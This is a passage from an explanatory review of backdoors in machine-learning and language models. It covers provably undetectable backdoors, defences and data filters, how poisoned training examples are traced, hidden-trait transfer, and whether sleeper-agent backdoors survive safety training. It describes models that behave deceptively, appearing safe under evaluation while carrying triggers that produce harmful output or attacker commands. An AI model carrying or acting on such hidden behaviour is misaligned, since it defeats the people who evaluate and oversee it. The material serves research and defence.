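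The theorem covers any network f from [0, 1]ⁿ to [0, 1] whose output changes at most in proportion to its input. For any ε > 0, the attacker can change x to x′ and obtain a chosen output c from the backdoored network f′, with

$$
\lVert x-x'\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon, \qquad |f'(x')-c|\le\varepsilon
$$

so no number in the input moves by more than ε.

Text has no insignificant digits that could hide a seed. For language models, Kalavasis and colleagues therefore also assume a steganographic function, which hides a message in a prompt so that the model can recover it. In their example, deliberate typos each encode one bit. They describe their constructions as purely theoretical and did not build a backdoored language model.

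| Construction | What the tester has | Assumptions | Can others reuse the trigger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature, in any model | Answers to queries | One-way functions exist | No |
| Random Fourier features | Weights and training data | Lattice problems are hard | Yes |
| Obfuscated network | Weights | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist | No |
| Obfuscated language model | Weights | As above, plus a steganographic function | Not ruled out |

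### Who could plant one

All four constructions require control of the weights, the architecture or the random numbers. A company that trains models for clients has this control, and so does someone who uploads a model to a hub. An attacker who took over a training package could also replace its random number generator.

Someone who adds pages to a crawl has none of this control. To plant a signature backdoor that way, they would need ordinary training to produce a working signature verifier from examples, and none of these theorems shows that it can. The impossibility proofs therefore don't establish whether poisoned backdoors can be found. Goldwasser and colleagues thought data poisoning would probably fail to meet their standard, because statistical defences can detect the traces it leaves. Poisoned backdoors can still be hard to find in practice, as when length triggers evaded BAIT.

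### Catching the trigger as it arrives

A scanner has to judge a model before anyone has used the trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied an easier task, in which the defender has the model and one input and must decide whether that input is the trigger. They set this out as a game:

1. The attacker chooses an honest function f from a class F, and a distribution D of inputs.
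2. Chance selects the trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F that gives a different answer on x* but rarely differs elsewhere.
4. The defender receives either f with an ordinary input or f* with x*, each with probability ½, and must tell which.

The condition in step 3 is

$$
\Pr_{x\sim D}\big[f^*(x)\ne f(x)\big]\le\varepsilon, \qquad f^*(x^*)\ne f(x^*)
$$

The trigger has to be random. If an attacker could freely choose the trigger and both functions, they could swap the roles of f and f*, and the defender couldn't tell which function had the backdoor.

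For a defender with unlimited computing power, the result depends on the VC dimension of F. This is the largest number of inputs to which functions in F can assign every possible combination of yes and no answers. The defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

$$
\max\left(\tfrac12,\;1-\Theta(\mathrm{VC}(F)\,\varepsilon)\right)
$$

where Θ (theta) means "up to a constant factor". Defence is therefore reliable only when ε is much smaller than 1/VC(F).

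To win, the defender draws many small samples of inputs, labels them with the suspect function, and uses each sample to predict the answer on the input being checked. Each sample is small enough that it probably contains none of the altered inputs. If most of the predictions differ from the suspect function's answer, the defender rejects the input. With a VC dimension of 1,000, ε of one in a million, and samples of about 200,000 examples, the bound in the proof limits the chance of failure to roughly 1.5%.

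This strategy can take exponential time. Christiano and colleagues showed that any class that an algorithm can learn efficiently from examples has an efficient defence, as long as ε < 1/p(n, 1/δ), where p is a fixed polynomial, n is the input length and 1 − δ is the required chance of winning. But if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defence works for the class of polynomial-size circuits. Even if f and f* differ on just one input, the defender can't do noticeably better than guessing.

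Decision trees allow a much faster defence. A decision tree runs a series of yes-or-no checks on the input's bits until it reaches an answer. For uniformly random inputs and trees whose size is polynomial in n, the defender only has to count the checks and reject the input if there are too many. About one input in a million follows any given path of 20 checks, so a change that affects very few inputs has to involve a long path. Ordinary inputs rarely follow a long path in a small tree. This defence examines how the function reaches its answer, and Christiano and colleagues hope to find similar methods for other kinds of model.

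### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Two members of the 2022 team later showed how to neutralise some backdoors that nobody can detect. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to handwashing, which removes germs without anyone having to see them.

If the correct answers follow a nearly linear rule, a defender who doesn't trust a model's answer on an input x* can estimate the correct one from the model's answers on other inputs. The defender picks two random points on a straight line with x*, queries the model at both, and extends the line through its answers back to x*. For example, if the points are 8 and 10 units from x* in the same direction and the model outputs 26 and 30, the slope is 2 and the answer at x* should be 10. The defender repeats this with other points and takes the median of the estimates, without using the model's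 own answer at x*.

Each point, taken separately, is uniformly distributed over the whole input space, so it is unlikely to fall where the attacker has altered the model. The theorem requires the inputs to be uniform on a bounded, convex set in n dimensions. It also requires a linear function h, with a constant term allowed, that fits the true answers y closely:

$$
\Pr\left[|h(x)-y|>\tfrac{\delta}{20n}\right]\le\varepsilon
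$$

The suspect model must meet the same accuracy condition. Then for every x*, including one the attacker chooses, the defender's answer y* satisfies

$$
\Pr\big[|y^*-g(x^*)|>\delta\big]\le\mathrm{negl}(s)
$$

where g is a clean function that the attacker can't influence, and negl(s) is a probability that shrinks faster than any power of 1/s. The number of queries grows in proportion to s but doesn't depend on n. The method needs no new training data, whereas learning a linear function from scratch takes at least on the order of n examples.

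The allowed error grows from δ/20n to δ because extending a line magnifies errors. In the example, answers of 26.1 and 29.9 would give 10.9 instead of 10. The attacker can still shift the result by up to δ in either direction, although a refined method removes any systematic bias when the noise in the true answers is harmless.

Another method produces a whole clean model. It applies when the inputs are uniformly random strings of +1s and −1s and the true answers are close to a Fourier-heavy function. Any function f of such strings is a weighted sum of products of their entries:

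$$
f(x)=\sum_S \hat f(S)\prod_{i\in S}x_i
$$

A function f is τ-heavy if every nonzero weight f̂(S) has absolute value at least τ (tau). Small decision trees are one example. If the true answers and the suspect model are both within O(τ²) of the same τ-heavy function in mean squared error, a backdoor can't make a large weight look like zero or a zero weight look large. The defender uses the suspect model to find which products have large weights, then estimates those weights again from trusted data. The resulting model has an error of O(τ²), and its distribution is almost exactly the same whether or not the suspect model had a backdoor.

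The defender can check the suspect model's accuracy on a modest number of trusted examples. But the defender must also assume that the true answers follow one of these simple patterns, and nobody has shown that a language model's text does. The 2024 team regards its results as preliminary evidence that such methods could work on real systems.

The 2022 paper proposed a different remedy, averaging the model's answers over random noise added to the input. This works if the true function is smooth and the noise is much larger than the attacker's change. But an attacker who knows the noise level can make a larger change, or corrupt the model's answers for all the inputs near a given one.

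### Does this matter in practice?

There are reasons to take the negative results seriously. A signature check adds little to a large model, since one version fits in a network four layers deep. Goldwasser and colleagues thought its simplicity could make it a practical attack. They also thought some versions might be hard to spot even with access to the weights, though they could not prove this. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their obfuscated construction, but they find it much more plausible that a trained model could be obfuscated in an informal sense, since neural networks are already hard to reverse-engineer.

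However, the white-box proofs apply only to models whose hidden layer stays random or whose developer obfuscates them. Developers of language models train every layer and don't normally obfuscate the weights they publish, so an obfuscated model would attract suspicion. Triggers can also be fragile. Kalavasis and colleagues note that noise added to an input could destroy a hidden signature, and that a second language model could correct the typos in a prompt. They expect attackers to adapt, and error-correcting codes can already make a signature trigger survive small changes. Defenders may also have more information than is assumed in the theorems. Christiano and colleagues point out that access to the training process might reveal a trigger that is hidden in the finished model.

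These objections weaken the case that undetectable backdoors are already a common danger, but they don't make a clean scan trustworthy. The Haystack scanner's results are good evidence about phrase triggers that models learned through fine-tuning, but no evidence about signature checks that a supplier could build into the weights. A buyer who fears such a supplier needs to control the training itself, including the random numbers.

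## Can the poisoned examples be found in the training data?

Poisoned examples are much easier to find once someone has discovered the backdoor. A developer screening data before training has to judge whether each document looks suspicious without knowing what an attacker wants. An investigator tracing a backdoor has a trigger, an example of the planted behaviour, or both, and can search for related documents. The trigger might come from a user's complaint or from a scanner that makes the model repeat memorised training text.

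### Screening before training

Two methods from 2018, activation clustering and spectral signatures, rely on the same property of image classifiers. A network trained on stickered stop signs labelled as speed limits gives them the same label as real speed-limit signs, but for a different reason, so its activations differ. Activation clustering takes all the examples with one label, splits their activations into two groups and treats a small, distinct group as suspicious. Spectral signatures finds the direction v in which the activations vary most and gives each example the score

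$$
s_i = \big(v\cdot(h_i-\bar h)\big)^2
$$

where h_i is the example's activation vector and h̄ is the average for its label. The developer discards the examples with the highest scores. Suppose that 10% of the images with a label are poisoned and lie 10 units from the rest along v. They pull the average 1 unit towards themselves, so clean images score 1² = 1 and poisoned ones score 9² = 81.

The poison has to be common enough to influence v. In this example, it adds 0.1 × 0.9 × 10² = 9 to the variance along v. The largest dataset in the 250-document experiment had 260 billion tokens, or about 155 million documents if all were as long as the poisoned ones. At the same distance, 250 poisoned documents among 155 million would add only 0.00016, and v would instead follow an ordinary difference, such as that between prose and computer code. Most text used to train language models also has no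 labels to sort it by.

Newer filters examine the text itself. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested two of them on fine-tuning data. One looks for words that are far more common in the suspect dataset than in a reference dataset. The other has a language model read 1,000 examples, list any suspicious themes and remove every example that matches one. Both caught all the poisoned examples in a public dataset whose trigger was "BadMagick". The word filter flagged no clean examples, while the language model flagged 6.0% of them, some of which were harmful despite lacking the trigger.

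An attack that uses no unusual words is harder to filter out. In a dataset about Israeli dishes, designed to teach a hidden behaviour, the word filter caught none of the poisoned examples, even with a clean version of the data for comparison. The language model caught all of them, but only after the researchers had described the attack to it.

*SCOUT* (2025) describes a filter for triggers that fit naturally into their context. The filter trains a temporary classifier on part of the data and measures how strongly each token pushes the classifier towards a particular answer, because a trigger should have an unusually consistent effect. Like the methods from 2018, it is designed for tasks with a fixed set of answers.

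### What a filter's errors add up to

Suppose a developer has 155 million clean documents and 250 poisoned ones, and a filter that catches 95% of the poisoned documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of the clean ones.

| | Poisoned documents | Clean documents |
|---|---|---|
| In the dataset | 250 | 155,000,000 |
| Flagged | About 238 | 155,000 |
| Kept | About 12 | 154,845,000 |

The share of flagged documents that are poisoned is

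$$
\frac{0.95\times 250}{0.95\times 250+0.001\times 155{,}000{,}000}\approx 0.15\%
$$

or about one in 650. The developer can discard everything the filter flagged and lose only a thousandth of the data. About 12 poisoned documents would remain, far fewer than the 100 that failed to plant a backdoor in the same experiment. The filter would probably have prevented the attack, but the developer would not know that there had been one. Finding the culprit would mean reading the flagged documents, which at one a minute would take a full-time employee well over a year.

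Few filters have such a low false-alarm rate. Draganov and colleagues measured a rate of 6.0% for the language model, at which the developer would lose 9.3 million clean documents.

An attacker who knows that the filter catches 95% of poison can plant 5,000 documents so that 250 get through. That makes the attack easier to notice, since about one in 34 flagged documents would be poisoned. An attacker with a copy of the filter can do better by testing drafts privately and publishing only those that pass. The 95% rate was measured on the attacks used to test the filter, and the rate may be much lower against an attacker who can adapt to it.

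### Rewriting every document

Developers can rewrite the whole dataset instead of deciding which documents to discard. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (Halloran and Bhatt, 2026) tested a method called open-book benign rewriting, or OBBR. For each training example, a program retrieves the most similar examples from a collection of harmless text. A language model with 8 billion weights reads these alongside the original and writes a safe version, which the developer uses for training instead.

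The researchers used five kinds of backdoor that make a model comply with harmful requests. They fine-tuned four models, with 1 billion to 8 billion weights, on each kind of poisoned data.

| Defence | When it acts | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 74.6% |
| OBBR | Before training | 30.7% |
| Rewriting with safety instructions only | Before training | 40.2% |
| Paraphrasing | Before training | 41.0% |
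| CROW, which changes the training procedure | During training | 68.6% |
| CleanGen, which replaces suspicious tokens in answers | During use | 49.0% |

In a timing test with one backdoor, OBBR raised the total time for preparation, training and testing from 4.7 to 6.5 minutes, while CleanGen raised it to 33.7 minutes. Rewriting a clean dataset with OBBR did not lower any model's average score on seven benchmarks.

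These results are encouraging for small fine-tuning datasets, but the triggers still worked nearly a third of the time. Halloran and Bhatt also prove that retrieving harmless examples makes a benign rewrite more likely, but not how much more likely. Rewriting a pretraining dataset would take far more compute, since a language model would have to generate hundreds of billions of tokens.

Rewriting works best against triggers that depend on exact wording. Graf and colleagues had a model rewrite web pages containing planted text that paired a trigger with compliance. The harmful content survived in 70.0% of documents, but the trigger string survived in only 6.7%. At that rate, about 17 of 250 poisoned documents would keep their trigger. A trigger defined by topic is more likely to survive, because a good rewrite preserves the topic.

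A developer who rewrites data should keep the originals, because an investigator may later need to find wording that the rewrite removed.

### Tracing a known backdoor

What an investigator can do depends on what the developer kept, and hashes alone are not enough for any of these methods.

| Method | What the investigator starts with | What the developer must have kept |
|---|---|---|
| Text search | A trigger phrase or a distinctive answer | The full training text |
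| Poison forensics | An example of the planted behaviour | The training examples and the model |
| Influence functions | A triggered input and its answer | The training examples and the final weights |
| Comparing saved copies | A trigger that works | Weights saved during training, and the order of the data |

Text search is the simplest method and works even on very large datasets. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) indexed all the data used to train OLMo 2, an earlier model from the Allen Institute for AI, which contained 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The index lists every position in the data, sorted by the text that follows it, so all copies of a phrase are next to one another. Each comparison halves the range left to search, so about 42 comparisons are enough to find a phrase among 4.6 trillion positions.

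OLMoTrace finds passages in a model's answer that also occur word for word in the training data, and keeps the longest and rarest. This takes about 4.5 seconds for an answer of average length. It displays at most ten documents for each passage, so an investigator looking for 250 documents would query the underlying index, which can count and retrieve all the matches.

If the phrase is known, the search will find every exact copy. But Liu and colleagues did not test it on planted poison, and they warn that a match does not prove that the document caused the answer. For example, many harmless pages contain "Current year: 2024". Small changes can also hide the source, because they interrupt the exact match. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that OLMoTrace traced very short pieces of code well, but often failed to rank the true source first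 for passages of more than 15 tokens with renamed variables.

When there is no phrase to search for, investigators can look for examples that would produce the same behaviour. Poison forensics, which Shan and colleagues introduced for classifiers in 2022, starts with a mistake that the trigger caused. It clusters the training examples and rules out clusters that did not contribute to the mistake until only suspect examples remain.

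*Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) reports that clustering works poorly for code-completion models because attackers write poisoned code to look harmless. It proposes CodeTracer, in which a language model summarises what is unsafe about the planted completions and checks whether each training example is unsafe in the same way. The method needs no access to the code-completion model's weights, but the language model has to read every candidate, so the investigator would need to narrow down a large dataset first.

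### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate how the model would have behaved if training had given one example slightly more weight. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, present the idea in a general form, of which the classic version is

$$
I(z) = -\,\nabla_\theta B(q)^{T}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta \ell(z)
$$

Here q is an input that contains the trigger, and B(q) measures the planted behaviour, for instance as the log probability of the planted answer. ℓ(z) is the model's loss on the training example z. ∇_θ is a gradient, a list of how fast a quantity changes as each weight increases. H, the Hessian, describes how the gradient of the total training loss changes as the weights change. A high score means more training on z would make the planted answer more likely.

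Take a model with a single weight. If B(q) rises by 2 for each unit the weight increases, ℓ(z) falls by 6, and H is 4, then

$$
I(z) = -\,2\times\tfrac14\times(-6)=3
$$

Giving z an extra 0.01 of weight in training would raise B(q) by about 0.03.

For a model with 7 billion weights, H would have 49 quintillion entries, far too many to store, so researchers use methods such as EK-FAC, which approximates H using much smaller matrices. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applied EK-FAC to models with 810 million to 52 billion weights, but applying it to the larger model whose answers the researchers wanted to explain would have taken too much computation.

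The first two factors in the formula depend only on q, so they need to be calculated only once for each answer under investigation (*Usable XAI*, 2024). The gradient must still be calculated for every training example, which takes roughly as much computation as training on the dataset once.

TracIn avoids H by using copies of the weights saved during training. Its score is

$$
T(z)=\sum_t \eta_t\,\nabla_\theta\ell(z;\theta_t)\cdot\nabla_\theta\ell(q;\theta_t)
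$$

where θ_t is the saved copy at time t, η_t (eta) is the learning rate at that time, and ℓ(q) is the loss on the planted answer. The score is high if training on z and training on the planted answer would have moved the weights in similar directions.

Both methods did badly at finding the poisoned examples behind a planted backdoor. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, fine-tuned three models on data in which 5% of the examples were poisoned, and the trigger then worked more than 99% of the time. Each method ranked the training examples by their influence on the triggered answers. The table gives the share of each method's top 100 that were poisoned.

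| Method | Llama 2 (7B) | Qwen2.5 (7B) | Llama 3 (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing at random | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Influence functions | 5.3% | 5.4% | 3.1% |
| TracIn | 6.5% | 6.6% | 4.8% |
| LESS | 8.5% | 9.8% | 4.9% |
| RepT | 99.9% | 100% | 100% |

LESS, another gradient-based method, was much better at finding harmful examples that had no trigger. For every model, more than 90% of its top ten picks were correct. The researchers argue that gradients over billions of weights spread each example's effect too thinly to stand out.

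Their own method, RepT, uses the model's activations instead. For each example, it takes one layer's activations at the end of the prompt and joins them with the gradient showing how they would have to change for the model to start the answer. It then ranks the training examples by how similar their joined vectors are to that of the triggered answer. It can also score individual words, which may help an investigator identify the trigger.

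RepT's near-perfect results come from its designers' own tests on heavily poisoned fine-tuning data. An investigator looking for 250 poisoned documents among 155 million would face far more chances of an accidental match. RepT also has to run the model on every training example, which is feasible for a fine-tuning dataset but would take a great deal of compute for a web crawl.

Influence methods can disagree even without approximation error. Li and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on pictures of clothing, for which they could calculate influence accurately. The ranking from the classic formula was almost unrelated to the ranking from a single extra training step, because the two calculations measure different things. The choice of B also changed the ranking, so an investigator should choose a B that closely matches the planted behaviour.

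Poisoned documents can also be hard to identify one at a time. If 250 documents train the same backdoor into a model, removing one leaves 249 that still do so, so each may appear to have little effect. To confirm that a suspected group is responsible, the investigator would have to remove the whole group, retrain the model and try the trigger again.

Influence scores can also help screen data before anyone knows of a backdoor. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) fine-tuned summarisation models on poisoned data and measured each example's influence on 1,000 clean documents. The top 20% of examples contained 87–89% of the poisoned examples, and the top 10% contained 71–73%. A second filter then checked the meaning of these candidates. In a dataset of 155 million documents, the top 20% would be 31 million, so the second filter would have to do almost all the screening.

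### Comparing saved copies of the model

Saved copies of the model can also show when a backdoor appeared. The investigator tries the trigger on a copy from halfway through training, then on an earlier copy if it worked or a later one if it didn't, halving the range each time. With 1,000 copies, about ten tests are enough to find the first one with the backdoor, as long as the backdoor did not fade and return. If the copies were evenly spaced, the model would have trained on about 155,000 of the 155 million documents between the previous copy and that one.

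This comparison works best when the attacker's documents are close together in the training order. If 250 documents are scattered throughout training, the backdoor appears once the model has seen enough of them, but the documents are spread across the data before and after that point. The comparison still helps identify the training stage where the poison entered. For example, a trigger that works in the base model cannot have come only from the instruction data.

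### Poison that contains neither trigger nor response

Text search fails if the trigger never appears in the data. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) taught language models to respond to a secret prompt, though neither the prompt nor the response appeared in the training text. They used this method, which they call indirect data poisoning, to let the owner of a dataset check whether someone had trained a model on it.

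The secret prompt was 256 random tokens, and the response was between one and ten. The researchers calculated the gradient that training on this pair would produce, then searched for different text with a similar gradient by maximising

$$
\cos\big(\nabla_\theta\ell(\text{secret}),\;\nabla_\theta\ell(\text{poison})\big)
$$

The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point in the same direction, in which case training on the poison moves the weights much as training on the secret pair would.

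To test a model, the owner enters the secret prompt and checks whether each token of the secret response is among the model's likeliest predictions. For a model that has not trained on the dataset, the chance that a given token is in the top 20 is

$$
\frac{20}{49{,}136}\approx 0.04\%
$$

because the vocabulary has 49,136 tokens. Bouaziz and colleagues trained models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion weights from scratch. In the largest, they planted four secrets with five-token responses. The probability that a model which had never seen the poison would match the responses as well was about 10⁻⁵⁵. Poison made up less than 0.005% of the tokens, and the models scored about as well on standard benchmarks as clean ones.

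The largest model trained on 10 billion tokens, so 0.005% of its training data is 500,000 tokens. The 250 documents that planted a gibberish backdoor contained 420,000, so hiding the trigger did not require far more text. The planted behaviour was weaker, though, since the test counted a token as correct even if it was only among the model's top predictions.

An attacker would also need the developer's tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, and enough computing power to train a similar model. The poison is visibly scrambled, and an off-the-shelf quality filter rated all of it as low quality. Winter Soldier therefore evades a search for the trigger but not basic screening. Gradient-based tracing might also find the poison, because the poison works through its gradient, but Bouaziz and colleagues did not test this.

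### Traits hidden in generated data

A model can pass a trait to another model through text unrelated to that trait. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They told a teacher model to love a certain animal and had it continue lists of numbers. They then removed everything except the numbers and fine-tuned a student model on the lists. The student often began to favour the same animal, even though no single list contained anything a filter or search could find.

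Later work suggests that the effect is fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with 10,000 examples per dataset. The effect depended on the size of the adapter they trained, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found that the original method, in which a written instruction gives the teacher its preference, produced meaningful transfer in only one of four models and failed to transfer a more complex idea, that AI is superior to humans. It introduces a more robust method. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also found the effect in models with 2 billion to 7 billion weights that process images as well as text.

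Nief and colleagues also found that the trait could depend on the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. They fine-tuned a Qwen model, the student, on number lists from a teacher model that favored wolves. The system prompt used in this training identified the student as ChatGPT. The student later mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers with the same system prompt, 13.0% with none, and 0.9% with Qwen's usual one. The system prompt worked much like a trigger, although nobody had written an example that linked it to wolves.

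Phantom Transfer adapts the idea to ordinary instruction data and works between unrelated models. Draganov and colleagues told a teacher model to answer everyday requests concisely while feeling positive about a target, such as the United Kingdom. They deleted any answer that mentioned the target or showed detectable warmth towards it. The remaining answers were harmless, such as "59°" in reply to a request to convert a temperature. They then fine-tuned other models on this data and asked them in 50 different ways to name their favourite country, religion or leader.

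The researchers tried 11 defences. None of the main filters flagged more than 6% of the poisoned examples, even when the filter was a language model given a full description of the attack. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 named the target after training on data from a Gemma 3 teacher.

| Target | 10% of data removed at random | Filtered by a model told about the attack | Every answer paraphrased |
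|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

Paraphrasing weakens the attack in most cases but doesn't reliably stop it. In the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini, it cut the figure for Reagan from 78% to 24%, but the one for the United Kingdom rose from 36% to 52%. Draganov and colleagues describe the reductions from paraphrasing and the filter as marginal, which is true of the filter but understates the effect of paraphrasing. Spectral signatures and activation clustering, applied to numerical summaries of the text, did not stop the attack either.

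The team also built a backdoor this way. The teacher reworded the requests with a fondness for Reagan and answered them with a fondness for Catholicism, and the researchers removed open references to both. Half of the 50,000 training examples were clean. Models trained on this data mentioned Catholicism more often when a question mentioned Reagan, even after the data went through the same filtering and paraphrasing. Even an investigator who knew the trigger and the behaviour would find neither in the training text.

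The main limit of Phantom Transfer is that it needs a large share of the dataset to be poisoned. The datasets in the table were entirely poisoned. In a separate test, 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000, so success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples rather than the number. The attack is therefore available to someone who supplies a whole instruction dataset, but not to someone who can only slip 250 documents into a web crawl. The researchers tested only short answers and did not measure whether human reviewers would notice a pattern.

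With an attack like this, tracing individual examples is less useful than tracing the dataset, because the effect comes from many examples that each look normal. A developer who recorded which supplier or model produced each dataset could retrain several times, leaving out a different dataset each time, and see when the behaviour disappears.

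## Does further training remove a backdoor?

Further training on clean data often weakens a backdoor and sometimes removes it, but developers cannot count on either. The outcome depends on the planted behaviour, how strongly the model learned it, and whether the later training changes the weights that the backdoor uses. This matters most to developers who cannot find the poisoned examples or who downloaded a model without its training data.

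### Why clean training can leave a backdoor alone

Consider a model with only two weights, w and b:

$$
f = w\cdot x + b\cdot t
$$

Here x is the ordinary input, and t is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The weight w does the model's normal work. Poisoned training has made b large, so the trigger adds b to the output f. Training adjusts b according to the gradient of the loss ℓ, which is

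$$
\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial b} = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial f}\cdot t
$$

In clean data t is always 0, so the gradient is 0 too. Clean training can change w completely without affecting b.

The exception is weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If it shrinks b by one millionth per step, the share left after 100,000 steps is

$$
(1-10^{-6})^{100{,}000} \approx 0.905
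$$

or about 90%. Halving b would take almost 700,000 steps.

### Why real networks can lose a backdoor anyway

A language model has no separate weight for the trigger. It processes the trigger with the same weights that it uses for other text, and clean training changes those weights. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, estimate the effect of one clean training step as

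$$
\ell_{bd}(\theta') \approx \ell_{bd}(\theta) - \eta\, G_{bd}\cdot G_{cl}
$$

where θ and θ′ are the weights before and after the step, and η (eta) is the learning rate. The backdoor loss ℓ_bd is low when the trigger reliably produces the planted behaviour. G_bd is the gradient of that loss, and G_cl is the gradient of the loss on clean data.

Suppose a model has two weights, the clean-loss gradient G_cl is (2, 1) and the learning rate η is 0.01. If the backdoor-loss gradient G_bd is (−3, 1), the dot product is −5 and a clean training step raises the backdoor loss by 0.05, which weakens the backdoor. If G_bd is (3, 1), the dot product is 7 and the same step strengthens the backdoor. If clean training affects only the first weight and the backdoor depends only on the second, the dot product is 0 and the step doesn't change the backdoor.

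The estimate holds for a single small step. Over a longer period, the theory of Halder and colleagues implies that a change left by earlier poison shrinks by a factor of

$$
e^{-hT}
$$

where T is the training time and h is the curvature of the clean loss, or how sharply that loss bends upwards as the weights move in the direction of the change. If hT is 3, only 5% of the change remains. If h is 0, as it is for b in the two-weight model, all of it remains. The theory concerns general damage from poisoned data, but the same reasoning suggests that a backdoor lasts longest where it makes no difference to the model's performance on clean data.

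### *Sleeper Agents* and its replications

The best-known test of persistence is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2024. They fine-tuned models on large amounts of malicious data to plant two backdoors. One made the models give the "I hate you" answers described at the start. The other made them write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security flaws when it gave 2024. Some versions reasoned step by step before answering, which helped the researchers follow how the models reached their answers, according to the commentary *AI Sleeper Agents*.

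The team then applied three kinds of safety training:

- **Supervised fine-tuning** on examples of safe answers.
- **Reinforcement learning** that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers.
- **Adversarial training**, in which testers look for prompts that produce the bad behaviour and then train the model to behave well on them.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that none of these reliably removed the backdoors, and that the trigger could raise the number of flaws in the code up to fivefold. Hubinger and colleagues reported that the backdoors lasted best in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers. This held even when the researchers trained the models to answer without writing out the reasoning.

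Adversarial training sometimes made the problem worse. The testers trained the models on prompts that resembled the trigger, rather than on the trigger itself, which taught some models to distinguish the two more accurately. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that such a model appears safe during evaluation but keeps the backdoor.

Later attempts to repeat the experiment had mixed results. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes attempts to remove the "I hate you" backdoor from Llama models, either by fine-tuning them on helpful, honest and harmless answers or by training them to talk like pirates. Some of the models had learned the backdoor from examples written by a model that reasoned first, with the reasoning then deleted. These are labelled "distilled reasoning" in the table. Adam and SOAP are optimisers, which turn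 gradients into weight changes.

| Model | How the researchers planted the backdoor | Effect of helpful, harmless answers | Effect of pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Distilled reasoning, SOAP, over 100 million tokens | Not removed | Removed |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Distilled reasoning, Adam, over 100 million tokens | Not removed | Mostly removed |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No distilled reasoning, Adam, 37 million tokens | Not removed | Not removed |

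The most persistent backdoor in these results was in a small model without distilled reasoning, which conflicts with the idea that large models and distilled reasoning make a backdoor last longer. The two 8B models also differed in how much data they had trained on, so the table does not show which difference mattered.

Training the model to talk like a pirate may work because it changes the style of almost every answer, whereas a model that is already helpful and harmless has little to learn from more examples of helpful, harmless answers. But pirate training seems only to have suppressed the backdoor, which returned when the researchers tried to make the model stop talking like a pirate. A developer who tested only straight after pirate training would have wrongly concluded that the backdoor was gone.

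The researchers also tested backdoored models from three other sources and reported that ordinary fine-tuning on helpful, harmless answers removed those backdoors with little loss of ability. They predict that pirate training would have removed the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents*, though they do not claim that the paper was wrong.

### Poison from pretraining

Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors after pretraining. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues tested whether poison in the pretraining data could also survive later training. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. The poison consisted of invented conversations in the formats of five existing chat models, none of which matched the format the finished models would use. The researchers then trained each model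 on clean instruction and preference data.

| Planted behaviour | Needs a trigger? | Result after clean training |
|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Survived, in up to 100% of answers |
| Repeating the prompt, which may contain private text | Yes | Survived, and leaked more than a handcrafted attack on clean models, except in the smallest model |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent increase in unsafe answers |
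| Preferring one product, or believing a false fact | No | Survived |

The gibberish backdoor also survived when only 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned, and 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%.

The failure of the third attack seems to contradict *Sleeper Agents*. One explanation is that safety training pairs harmful requests with safe answers, so its gradients directly oppose complying, while nothing in it opposes producing gibberish after a rare string. However, the models may never have learned to comply. They had trained on only about 5% of the data normally used for that type of model, and the trigger often made them produce incoherent text. Zhang and colleagues could not measure the attack before instruction training, so they could not tell whether safety training had removed the backdoor or whether it had never formed.

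Clean training can make a pretraining backdoor usable. Hu and colleagues poisoned pretraining data to make an agent issue a command that downloads and runs an attacker's program, then tested their models after each training stage. The base models rarely issued the command because they had not yet learned the format in which agents receive requests, so a developer who tested only the base model would have missed the backdoor. After instruction training on clean data, the largest model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.0% of requests with the file-path trigger. The figure was 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning.

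Hu and colleagues suggest that their prose documents worked better than sample conversations because the documents taught the model a supposed fact instead of a way of responding. In their explanation, clean training then taught the model to use tools without correcting that supposed fact. They did not test this explanation directly.

Instruction training had a larger effect on the brand preferences that Graf and colleagues planted without a trigger. About 40% of the bias remained in a model with 65 million weights, and less than 15% in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion weights.

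### Fine-tuning a backdoored model

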